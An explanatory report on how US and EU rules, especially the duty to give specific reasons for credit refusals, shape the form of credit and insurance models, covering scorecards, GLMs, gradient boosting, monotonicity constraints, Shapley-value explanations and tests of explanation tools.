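# Restrictions on model form in credit and insurance, and what they suggest about limits on frontier AI

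## Credit and insurance models and the rules that reach them

A credit model estimates the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a loan, and an insurance pricing model estimates what a policyholder's claims will cost. Lenders and insurers have built such models statistically for decades, under rules from US federal agencies, state insurance departments and international bodies of bank supervisors. Many of these rules concern data, but others concern model form, the mathematical structure (such as a sum of points or a collection of decision trees) that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Firms have complied with the rules, avoided them and lobbied to change them. Their record is relevant to the newer question of whether governments could limit how developers build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or how capable those models may become.

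American law does not confine lenders to an approved list of simple models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes adverse action (refuses credit, or changes its terms for the worse) must notify the applicant and disclose either the main reasons or the right to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows various methods of picking reasons out of a credit-scoring system and names no permitted type of model. Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, likewise conclude that the act and the regulation prescribe no specific mathematical techniques. Several of them worked for a lender or for firms that sell modelling software and advice, so they had an interest in a permissive reading, but the commentary supports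 their conclusion. Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk contains no list of approved models either, and in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) the agencies disclaim "prescriptive requirements" altogether. If lenders use a narrower range of models than statisticians can offer, the legal reasons are mostly duties that affect model form indirectly.

### What the models predict

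The outcome in a credit model is usually yes or no, depending on whether the borrower defaulted or fell seriously behind within a set period. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a developer builds such a model. The developer collects a sample of past accounts, traditionally including at least 1,500 that went bad, and computes characteristics of each borrower as of one date. Statistical software then finds which characteristics best predict repayment afterwards, typically over the next 18 to 24 months for a general credit score. The finished model typically uses eight to fifteen of them. Lenders use the score to decide whom to solicit, whether to lend, what interest rate to charge and how to manage the account.

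The scores separate people sharply by credit risk. According to figures in the report from Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, about 40% of new accounts went seriously bad among people who scored below 520, compared with under 1% among people who scored 760 or more.

Insurers predict amounts as well as events. The *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists the usual targets as claim frequency, claim severity (the cost per claim) and pure premium (the expected cost of claims per insured unit). Pure premium is frequency multiplied by severity, and the insurer's price covers it plus expenses and profit. An insurer therefore needs the right amount for each customer, whereas a lender can often work with a ranking of applicants and a cut-off.

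### One applicant, several kinds of model

Suppose an applicant uses 85% of her credit limit, has a credit file only two years old and recently paid a bill late. A scorecard adds up points for each characteristic. With invented numbers, she might start at 200 points and lose 32 for heavy use of credit, 20 for the short file and 48 for the late payment. Her score of 100 is below the lender's pass mark of 120, so the lender refuses the loan.

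Developers usually derive such points from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The sum is on the scale of log odds. Odds compare the chance of default with the chance of repayment, so a rise in default risk from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, or adds 0.81 to their natural logarithm, in an illustration from Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. For the applicant above, let the sum start at −3 and let the three facts add 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2. The total is z = −0.5, and the formula

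p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

gives a default probability of about 38%. The scorecard is the same model on another scale, with 40 points lost for each unit of log odds.

Both versions give heavy use of credit the same weight in every file. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a conventional scorecard assigns utilisation of 85% one value, whether the file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent arrears. A model that allows interactions can let the effect of one characteristic depend on the others. In the invented example, it might add 0.3 to the log odds for heavy utilisation in the spotless file and 1.3 in the troubled one:

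| Rest of the record | Default risk with low utilisation | With high utilisation, separate effects | With high utilisation, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old file, no late payment | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Two-year file, recent late payment | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Logistic regression is a type of generalized linear model (GLM), in which a weighted sum of inputs determines some transformation of the predicted quantity. Insurers usually choose the logarithm, so effects that add up on the logarithmic scale multiply on the scale of money. In a worked example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2021), the predicted cost of a car claim starts at a base of $330.30. Multiplying by 12.182 for a driver aged 25 and by 0.861 for being married gives $3,464. The marriage factor lowers the prediction by about 14% at any age, so the model still treats the effects as separate. According to the NAIC white paper,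 most predictive models behind car and home insurance prices in 2020 were GLMs. The textbook containing the worked example remains on the society's exam syllabus, and *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of it.

Gradient boosting builds a prediction from many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree splits applicants into groups, for example by whether their utilisation is above or below 80%, and assigns a number to each group. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits first on utilisation and then on late payments can give high-utilisation applicants different numbers depending on whether they have paid late, so it can capture an interaction between the two variables that nobody specified in advance.

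Neural networks also find interactions automatically. A network forms many weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a non-linear function and feeds the results into further sums. These intermediate layers allow any input to alter the effect of any other. Without them, a network that outputs a single probability reduces to logistic regression.

A method's name often doesn't show whether it keeps effects separate. An actuary can write an interaction into a GLM by hand. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated car insurance data in which a 17-year-old man has 4.65 times the base frequency of claims and a 17-year-old woman 2.55 times. If that gap narrows with age, separate factors for sex and age cannot reproduce the change, and the actuary must add a term for the combination. Credit scorers get a similar result by using separate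 scorecards for different groups of borrowers. The Classic FICO model had ten in 2007, so the same credit utilisation could earn different points in different groups.

Boosting does not have to produce interactions. The method in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses trees with a single split, so each tree depends on one characteristic, and the trees add up to a points score that a person could total by hand. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, which adds one curve per characteristic and, if the developer wishes, interaction terms for selected pairs. A regulator who banned gradient boosting by name would therefore prohibit some simple scorecards and still allow the interactions in segmented ones. A workable limit on form has to specify a property of the finished model, such as separate effects for each characteristic.

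### Accuracy and direction

Researchers who compare these forms usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. For example, two defaulters and three people who repaid make six pairs, and a model that ranks the defaulter as riskier in five of them has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

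AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. Halving every estimated probability would leave AUC unchanged, but a bank that used the halved estimates to set interest rates or capital would badly understate its risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) therefore scores models on the accuracy of their probabilities as well as on AUC.

Monotonicity, the property named in Koklev's title, means that a model's prediction can move only one way as a given input rises and the others stay fixed. In credit, a higher ratio of debt to income should never lower the estimated risk, and a higher FICO score should never raise it. A logistic regression with one weight per input satisfies this condition automatically. A scorecard with separate points for each range of utilisation may violate it, and so may boosted trees, which can fit a chance dip in the data and estimate a lower risk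 for an applicant who owes more. Developers can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which two common boosting libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, enforce by restricting the splits a tree may make and the values it may assign.

A monotone model can still contain interactions. For example, a late payment may double the weight of utilisation, provided that higher utilisation never reduces the predicted risk. The constraint can also be wrong. Sudjianto and Burakov built a simulated population in which the effect of file age on default changes direction with utilisation. A developer who constrained file age to act in one direction would lose that pattern.

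### How the rules act on form

Regulators reach model form by four routes, and the routes differ in what a firm can do when its preferred model does not fit.

One is to demand information that only the model can supply. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore needs a model from which it can extract those reasons, usually as short standard statements called reason codes. A complex model meets this requirement if the lender can extract accurate reasons from it, so the pressure on model form eases as explanation methods improve.

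Other duties require a firm to satisfy a reviewer. Bank supervisors expect validation, in which qualified people test a model and challenge its design. Insurers submit rate filings, which contain their prices and the supporting models, and state regulators check that the rates are not "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". This test applies to prices and does not restrict model form, but the reviewer has to understand the model well enough to apply it. The NAIC acknowledged in its white paper that many state departments had no actuaries on staff and that newer methods would make oversight harder. An unfamiliar model form can therefore lead to questions and delay even where no law prohibits it. Reviewers can learn to examine new forms, and the NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) set out the information a regulator may need to do so for random forests (another method that combines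 many trees) and gradient boosting.

Under the internal ratings-based approach in the Basel framework's bank capital rules, a bank may use its own estimates of default risk to set its capital requirement only with its supervisor's permission. Without permission, the bank can still use the model to make lending decisions, but it must calculate its capital requirement by a standard method and loses a legal use of the model that is often valuable.

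Direct prescription, where the rule itself fixes part of the calculation, is the rarest route. California, for example, has a formula for the weight of different factors in car insurance prices. A firm whose model departs from the formula cannot comply by explaining or documenting the model better. It has to change the model, move outside the rule's scope or get the rule changed.

### Limits on form and limits on inputs

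Many of the best-known restrictions in finance apply to a model's inputs rather than its form. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, whatever model they use. Regulation B lets a scoring system consider age if the system is empirically based and statistically sound. Several US states bar insurers from using sex or credit history to price car insurance. Such rules can permit a neural network that omits the forbidden data and still prohibit a simple scorecard that awards points for sex.

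The two kinds of limit still affect each other. When a developer deletes a forbidden variable, other variables that correlate with it can take over part of its effect, and a flexible model has more ways of combining them into a substitute. Chalk and colleagues discuss an actuarial response, which is to estimate the forbidden variable's effect in the model and then ignore it when setting the price. Lenders are less able to do this. According to Hall and colleagues, regulators are unlikely to accept methods that use membership of a protected group even in training, and outside mortgages lenders may not collect data on race and ethnicity.

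Complexity can also enter a simple model through its inputs. An insurer can build a separate credit-score model and put the score into its GLM as a single variable. Chalk and colleagues recommend this because it makes the total effect of credit data on the price transparent. But the GLM keeps its form however complicated the credit-score model is, so a limit on the final model's form restricts little unless it also covers the models that supply its inputs.

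### Chronology

- 1950s to 1970s: Large retailers and finance companies took up credit scoring in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve's 2007 report. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974.
- 1987 to the mid-1990s: Vendors introduced general scores that relied on credit records alone, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended their use in mortgages. Logistic regression became the industry's default method by the 1990s. The literature review in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) maintains that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending, though the paper proposes a hybrid built on logistic regression and so has a stake in the claim.
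- 1997: The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. In the same year the Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips spoke of AI in consumer loan underwriting, as Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, recalled.
- 2006: The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, published a consolidated version of its second capital framework, which ties capital requirements to estimates of default risk.
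- 2011: In April US bank supervisors extended their guidance on models from validation to development and governance. In December the CFPB took over Regulation B and, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), reissued it without substantive change.
- 2020 to 2022: State insurance regulators adopted their white paper on reviewing GLMs and then added the appendix on tree-based models.
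- April 2026: The federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. They also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) records.

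## How the duty to give reasons for a refusal narrows the choice of model

Two federal statutes require American lenders to explain a refusal of credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to give its own reasons. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report or score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to provide information about that report. Neither statute directly limits the type of model, but the standard methods for identifying the reasons assume that each characteristic adds its own points to the applicant's score. When characteristics interact, the lender can no longer get the reasons directly from the model and has to choose a method for estimating how much each characteristic contributed to the refusal.

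### What a refused applicant must learn

Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If a refusal notice omits the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to request them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the reasons to be specific. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score", so a lender that relies on a score has to know what lowered it.

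The CFPB's official commentary is lenient about how lenders state their reasons. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but it describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful", and four has become the usual limit. A notice need only name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary is stricter about accuracy. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as "age of automobile". If one item, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the notice must name it.

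Many lenders combine a model's score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons for a refusal come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and the officer made the final decision. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but fails the officer's review therefore gets no explanation of the model.

The FCRA notice has a different purpose, and in it the lender must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required the notice to also include the applicant's score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's score, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it revised the sample notices. The lender may list a fifth factor if one of the five is the number of recent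 credit inquiries.

Disclosing these key factors does not satisfy ECOA, which requires the lender's reasons for the refusal. Suppose a lender's model combines a bureau score with income and time in the current job, and the lender refuses an applicant mainly because of income. The key factors might be late payments and heavy card use, which explain the bureau score, but the ECOA notice must still name income.

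### The "empirically derived" test

Regulation B also defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The definition sets standards for how a system is developed and validated, and is not a licence reserved for certain models. To qualify, the developer must compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period and build the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes. The developer must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate the system, and the lender must revalidate it periodically.

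The test determines only how a lender may use age. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a system that fails the test is a "judgmental system". Lenders may still use such a system, but it can consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. A gradient-boosted model can pass the test even though a simple points table that a manager drew up from experience fails it.

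The duty to revalidate also applies regardless of the model's form. The regulation does not specify how often a lender must do so. To revalidate, a lender might compare delinquency rates across score bands, or check whether recent applicants still resemble the population on which it validated the system. A lender that uses a system built on several lenders' pooled data must validate the system on its own data once that data is available.

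The rule on age does favour simple forms. Under Regulation B, a qualifying system may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, defined as 62 or older. Anyone can check a scorecard for this by reading the points for each age band. In a model with interactions, being 70 might raise the score on most files and lower it on a few. The lender would have to search for those cases or constrain the model to prevent them.

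### Calculating reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The two can produce different answers. In the following invented scorecard, higher points are better and the pass mark is 130:

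| | Utilisation | Delinquency | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 45 | 25 | 100 |
| Average near the pass mark | 45 | 55 | 30 | 130 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 65 | 40 | 145 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 |

The applicant did worst on utilisation when compared with people who barely passed, but worst on delinquency and best on utilisation when compared with everyone who applied. The lender may use either baseline, or any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of them. With only three factors, the notice would probably list them all, but on a scorecard with more factors, the choice of baseline can decide which four the applicant sees.

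A lender can therefore give two different but accurate explanations of the same refusal, depending on the baseline it uses. The near-pass baseline shows how the applicant differed from a successful one, which is more useful if she plans to apply again. The general baseline shows how she differed from the typical applicant.

Both methods need a separate score for each factor. An additive model produces these scores automatically, but a boosted model with interactions or a neural network produces only a total, so the lender must first construct the factor scores some other way. The commentary's allowance for "substantially similar" methods helps little, because without factor scores the lender has nothing to compare the results with.

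### Why interactions cause trouble

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a general method for explaining refusals. They compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would accept, and divide the difference between the two predictions among the factors. If the model is additive, each factor's share is the difference between the two applicants' values for that factor's term. If two factors interact, part of the difference in predictions comes from both together, and the lender needs a rule for splitting it.

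Their rule is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a refusal, start with the reference applicant and change the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. Record how much the score moves at each step. The result can depend on the order of the changes, so repeat the exercise for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average movement when that factor changes. For K factors, the value for factor k is

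φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S change before k. The shares of all the factors add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

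Now suppose that an applicant has two warning flags, heavy utilisation and a recent late payment. The pass mark is again 130. An applicant with neither flag scores 150, and one with both scores 90. Three models could produce those totals:

| Effect of the flags | Score with one flag | Shapley share of each flag | Result of removing one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each costs 30 points | 120 | 30 | Still refused, with 120 |
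| Only the combination costs points | 150 | 30 | Approved, with 150 |
| Either one costs the full 60 | 90 | 30 | Still refused, with 90 |

In the second model, whichever flag is counted first takes nothing off the score, and the other takes off 60, so each flag's average share is 30. An applicant who saw these shares would conclude that fixing one problem would raise her score to 120, which is still a refusal. In fact, fixing either one would reverse the decision. In the third model, whichever flag is counted first takes off 60 and the other takes off nothing. The average is again 30, but fixing only one problem would not raise her score.

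Another method is to remove each flag separately and measure the improvement. In the second model, this gives 60 points for each flag, so the total is twice the actual difference. In the third model, it gives zero for each flag, so the lender would have no reason to report. The two methods agree for the additive model.

The legal significance of this is less clear. Naming both flags would probably satisfy the commentary under any of the three models, since the lender need not explain how a factor counted or what would change the outcome. The risk is greater when many factors could fill the four places. If four other factors each lowered the applicant's score by 35 points, a ranking by Shapley value would leave out both flags, although their combination lowered it by 60 points and was the largest single cause of the refusal. The lender could report the combination as one reason, but only if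 it knew about the interaction. Interactions are easier to identify in a model with a few chosen ones than in a model with hundreds of trees.

The lender also has to choose a reference applicant. Nair and colleagues note that lenders commonly choose one with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that median values might be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest acceptable applicant, since that comparison would show the smallest change needed for approval. But the boundary between acceptance and refusal is an estimate, and the nearest point on it differs between applicants, so the lender might find its explanations hard to defend to several customers at once.

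Two other common explanation techniques, SHAP and LIME, also have limits. SHAP, an adaptation of the Shapley value, replaces the single reference applicant with averages over the data, which takes more computation. LIME fits a simple linear model around one applicant. According to Nair and colleagues, LIME fails to explain refusals when the refused and accepted applicants are far apart and a linear model does not fit the space between them.

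Restricting interactions also reduces the computation needed. If factors interact only in pairs, the method needs four evaluations of a two-factor function for each pair, or 760 for a model with 20 factors. If interactions are unrestricted, it needs one evaluation for every combination of values, or about a million (2^20) for each refused applicant. Lenders therefore have practical as well as legal reasons to limit how factors combine, and some have done so by constraining machine-learning models in advance.

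### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are statements of how enforcement agencies should read the law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is not a defence. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender might be unable to validate them for less interpretable models. The circular came closer to limiting model form than anything in Regulation B, because it implied that a lender should not use a model whose reasons it could not verify.

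The second circular, 2023-03, concerned the wording of reasons. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual model might be tempted to tick the nearest one. The CFPB warned that reasons could be unlawful if they were too broad or vague. Compliance Alliance, a compliance adviser to banks, reproduces an example from the circular in which a lender that considers only bank references should disclose "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". This stricter reading affects models that use unconventional data, because the more unusual the inputs are, the less likely a standard reason code is to describe them accurately.

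The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025. The statute, section 1002.9 and the commentary still require specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and applicants can still sue under the act. That text would be hard to reconcile with an exemption for models that nobody can explain. The withdrawal did remove a clear federal statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, and it probably reduced the risk to lenders that a federal agency would act on that view.

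The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. They also narrowed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A second rule that year dealt with data on small business lending (KPMG, 2026). The federal duty to give reasons, set out in section 1002.9 and its commentary, remained unchanged through this period of deregulation.

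### Colorado's new requirements

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and adds state duties from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce scores, predictions or recommendations that materially influence important decisions, including lending and insurance. The definition is wide enough to include an automated scorecard, but it exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

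A lender must disclose that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must also describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The consumer can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can also correct factual errors and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and access to the principal factors behind the model's output. The lender may keep source code, model weights and other trade secrets confidential, but if it cannot extract the principal factors from its model, the reviewer will lack required information.

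The act left the details to the state's attorney general. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further than the statute's wording by requiring specific principal reasons. Under the draft, a firm that cannot accurately explain those reasons does not comply. This is close to the position that the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier. A firm that relied on an intermediate score, such as a risk score, would also have to disclose the score and identify the personal data that produced it.

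The effect on ordinary credit refusals is smaller than this suggests. The 2024 law would have let banks claim full compliance if their regulators applied equivalent standards. Under the new law, a lender's ECOA notice is enough if it also meets the state's disclosure requirements. The August draft allowed lenders to keep their federal reasons and add only the information about the system and the consumer's rights. The draft had a larger effect on decisions that need no ECOA notice. In one of its examples, a bank that uses a model to send a credit card debt to a collection agency must explain the model's inferences about repayment. The rules the department later adopted expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

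Enforcement will be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 must give a firm 60 days to correct a violation where correction is possible. The attorney general's office also said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

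### Explanation rights in the European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the firm claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

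The duty can fall on the credit bureau as well as the lender. In an earlier case, C-634/21, the court held that a bureau's score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. American practice separates the bureau's role from the lender's more sharply. In a sample notice from Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the lender tells the applicant that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the specific reasons for it.

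The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds rights specific to lending. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by processing personal data automatically, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to express a view, and a review of the decision. The directive does not prescribe a model type or a number of reasons. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring, which depend partly on whether a model meets the Act's definition of AI.

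The Court of Justice also suggested that a firm could explain a result by showing how different personal data would have changed it. Such an explanation suits models with interactions better than a ranked list of factors does. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant with two flags that she would have passed if either had been absent, which the equal Shapley shares did not show. The lender can find this out for a model of any form by running it again with changed inputs. But if the model uses fifteen characteristics, many different changes may lead to approval, and some of them, such as having an older credit file, are of little use to a person who needs a loan now.

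## How lenders fitted machine learning to the reason-giving duty

Lenders that adopted machine learning still had to name the reasons for each refusal. Some restricted the model during training so that each characteristic had a simple and predictable effect on the score. Others left the model complex and calculated the reasons afterwards with a separate tool. Many now combine the two methods. Some banks use a complex model only to approve people whom a simpler model has refused.

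### Restricting the model during training

A common restriction is monotonicity, which lets an input move predicted risk in only one direction, so that the direction stated in a reason is true for every applicant. Models often learn that people who barely use their credit are riskier than moderate users, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), an account of practice at large banks by the non-profit research group FinRegLab. The reason "credit usage too high" would then be false for an applicant whom the model had marked down for low usage. Requiring that predicted risk never fall as usage rises prevents this mistake.

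Boosting libraries enforce the constraint while they grow each tree. Suppose a developer requires that estimated risk never falls as credit utilisation rises, and that the trees predict the log odds of default. With invented numbers, XGBoost might grow one tree as follows:

1. The algorithm considers a split at 50% utilisation. The data would give the low side a value of −0.2 and the high side +0.4. The values are in the right order, so the split is allowed. If the high side had come out lower, the algorithm would have rejected the split, however much it improved the fit.
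2. The algorithm takes the midpoint of the two values, 0.1, as a limit. No later group on the low side may have a value above 0.1, and no later group on the high side may have a value below it.
3. The algorithm then splits both sides by the age of the credit file. Old files on the low side get −0.25. A few old files on the high side happened to repay well, and the data alone would give them −0.3. The limit raises that value to 0.1.

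Without the limit, an applicant with an old file could lower her estimated risk by borrowing more. Rejecting splits is therefore not enough, because a later split on another characteristic can undo the order that an earlier one established. The finished model is the sum of its trees, and a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases, so the whole model satisfies the constraint. The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary, since any value of at least −0.25 would have preserved the order in this example. LightGBM offers less strict versions that take more computation.

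Neural networks need a different method. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus in the US, introduced a monotone network called NeuroDecision in the late 2010s and marketed it as a neural network that could supply reason codes. The mathematics of such networks is simplest with one intermediate layer, where the log odds of default are

z = b + Σ(j) v(j) × h( a(j) + Σ(i) w(i,j) × x(i) )

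Here x(i) is the applicant's value for characteristic i, scaled so that higher values should mean more risk. The weight w(i,j) connects that characteristic to intermediate unit j, v(j) connects the unit to the output, and h is a function that never falls. A small rise in x(i) changes z at the rate

Σ(j) v(j) × w(i,j) × h′(j)

where h′(j), the slope of h at unit j, is never negative. If the product v(j) × w(i,j) is also zero or more for every unit, z cannot fall. An ordinary network breaks this condition when a characteristic raises risk through one unit and lowers it through another. A developer can prevent that by restricting the signs of the weights during training.

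Monotonicity also simplifies the reasons. Suppose the lender compares a refused applicant with one who has the best possible value on every characteristic. Moving any characteristic from that value to the refused applicant's own can never lower the estimated risk, so no factor can receive a Shapley share that counts in her favour. But monotonicity does not determine how to divide the effect of an interaction, since all three models in the earlier example of two warning flags were monotone.

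Additive networks remove that difficulty. The developer gives each characteristic its own small network and adds up the outputs, so the model learns a separate curve for each characteristic. The explainable boosting machine does the same with trees. The lender can calculate reasons as it would from a scorecard. If the developer adds a few interactions, the lender knows which combinations to report. FinRegLab describes a looser version that limits how many inputs can feed each intermediate unit of a network. All these restrictions can make a model somewhat less accurate.

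### The commercial dispute over interpretable models

Zest AI sells machine-learning models to lenders and calculates the reasons for their refusals afterwards. In *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), the company argues against restricting the model, saying that lenders already use software to calculate reasons from simple models. It adds that reading a model's equation can mislead, because even a simple credit model may have a few dozen inputs, some of them ratios, and a heavily weighted input has little effect if it hardly varies between applicants. Zest AI also argues that less accurate models lead lenders to refuse people who would repay and to lend to people who cannot.

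The point about software is correct, but a lender has to choose a rule for dividing joint effects only when its model has interactions. Inspecting the model does not show which rule is right.

Like critics, Zest AI rejects some explanation tools. It rejects LIME because LIME explains a linear approximation rather than the model itself, and removing one variable at a time because that misses interactions. It defends Shapley values on the ground that they come from the lender's actual model, and software can calculate them exactly for tree-based models. This answers the CFPB's complaint, in its withdrawn circular, that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. But it does not justify Zest AI's description of Shapley's mathematics as "the only defensible way" to explain these models. The equal shares in the two-flag example were also exact, but they did not show whether fixing one problem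 would be enough.

Zest AI's opponents also have products to sell. In its paper, Zest AI blames "legacy players" for the campaign for interpretable models and cites a talk by Agus Sudjianto, then at Wells Fargo, and Scott Zoldi of FICO, whose scores compete with Zest AI's. H2O.ai, which sells software tools for building more transparent models, published a 2020 blog post by Patrick Hall, *5 Key Considerations for Machine Learning in Fair Lending*, in which he called the use of traditional black-box models on structured data "questionable" on both ethical and accuracy grounds.

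### Testing whether the reasons are true

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai and Zest AI, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity helped fund the work. The researchers trained models on credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 inputs each, and a boosted model and a larger neural network with 652 each. Some of the companies contributed their own models, including a boosted model with monotonicity constraints on 187 of its 192 inputs.

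The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to their boosted model, and treated them as refused. Five companies named four features as the reasons for each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four versions of open-source tools. Since nobody knew the true reasons, they judged each answer with two indirect tests.

One test looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named features. If the model would accept that person, something else must have caused the refusal. The other test changed the four features, usually in the direction that should lower risk, and measured the effect on the prediction. The average results for the complex models were:

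| Basis for choosing the four features | Similar applicants whom the model would accept | Change in estimated default risk | Refused applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive Shapley values (4 tools) | 4% | 4 points lower | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 1 point higher | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | None | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance. Two other tools used Shapley values but ranked them by size and ignored their sign. With one of them, the model would have accepted 24% of the similar applicants. Ignoring the sign is an elementary mistake here, because the tool could list a long credit history as a reason for refusing an applicant even when that history had greatly reduced her estimated risk. A lender can therefore send an untrue notice even if its Shapley values are sound. The weaker tools did much better on the simple models, so the choice of tool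 matters more as models become more complex.

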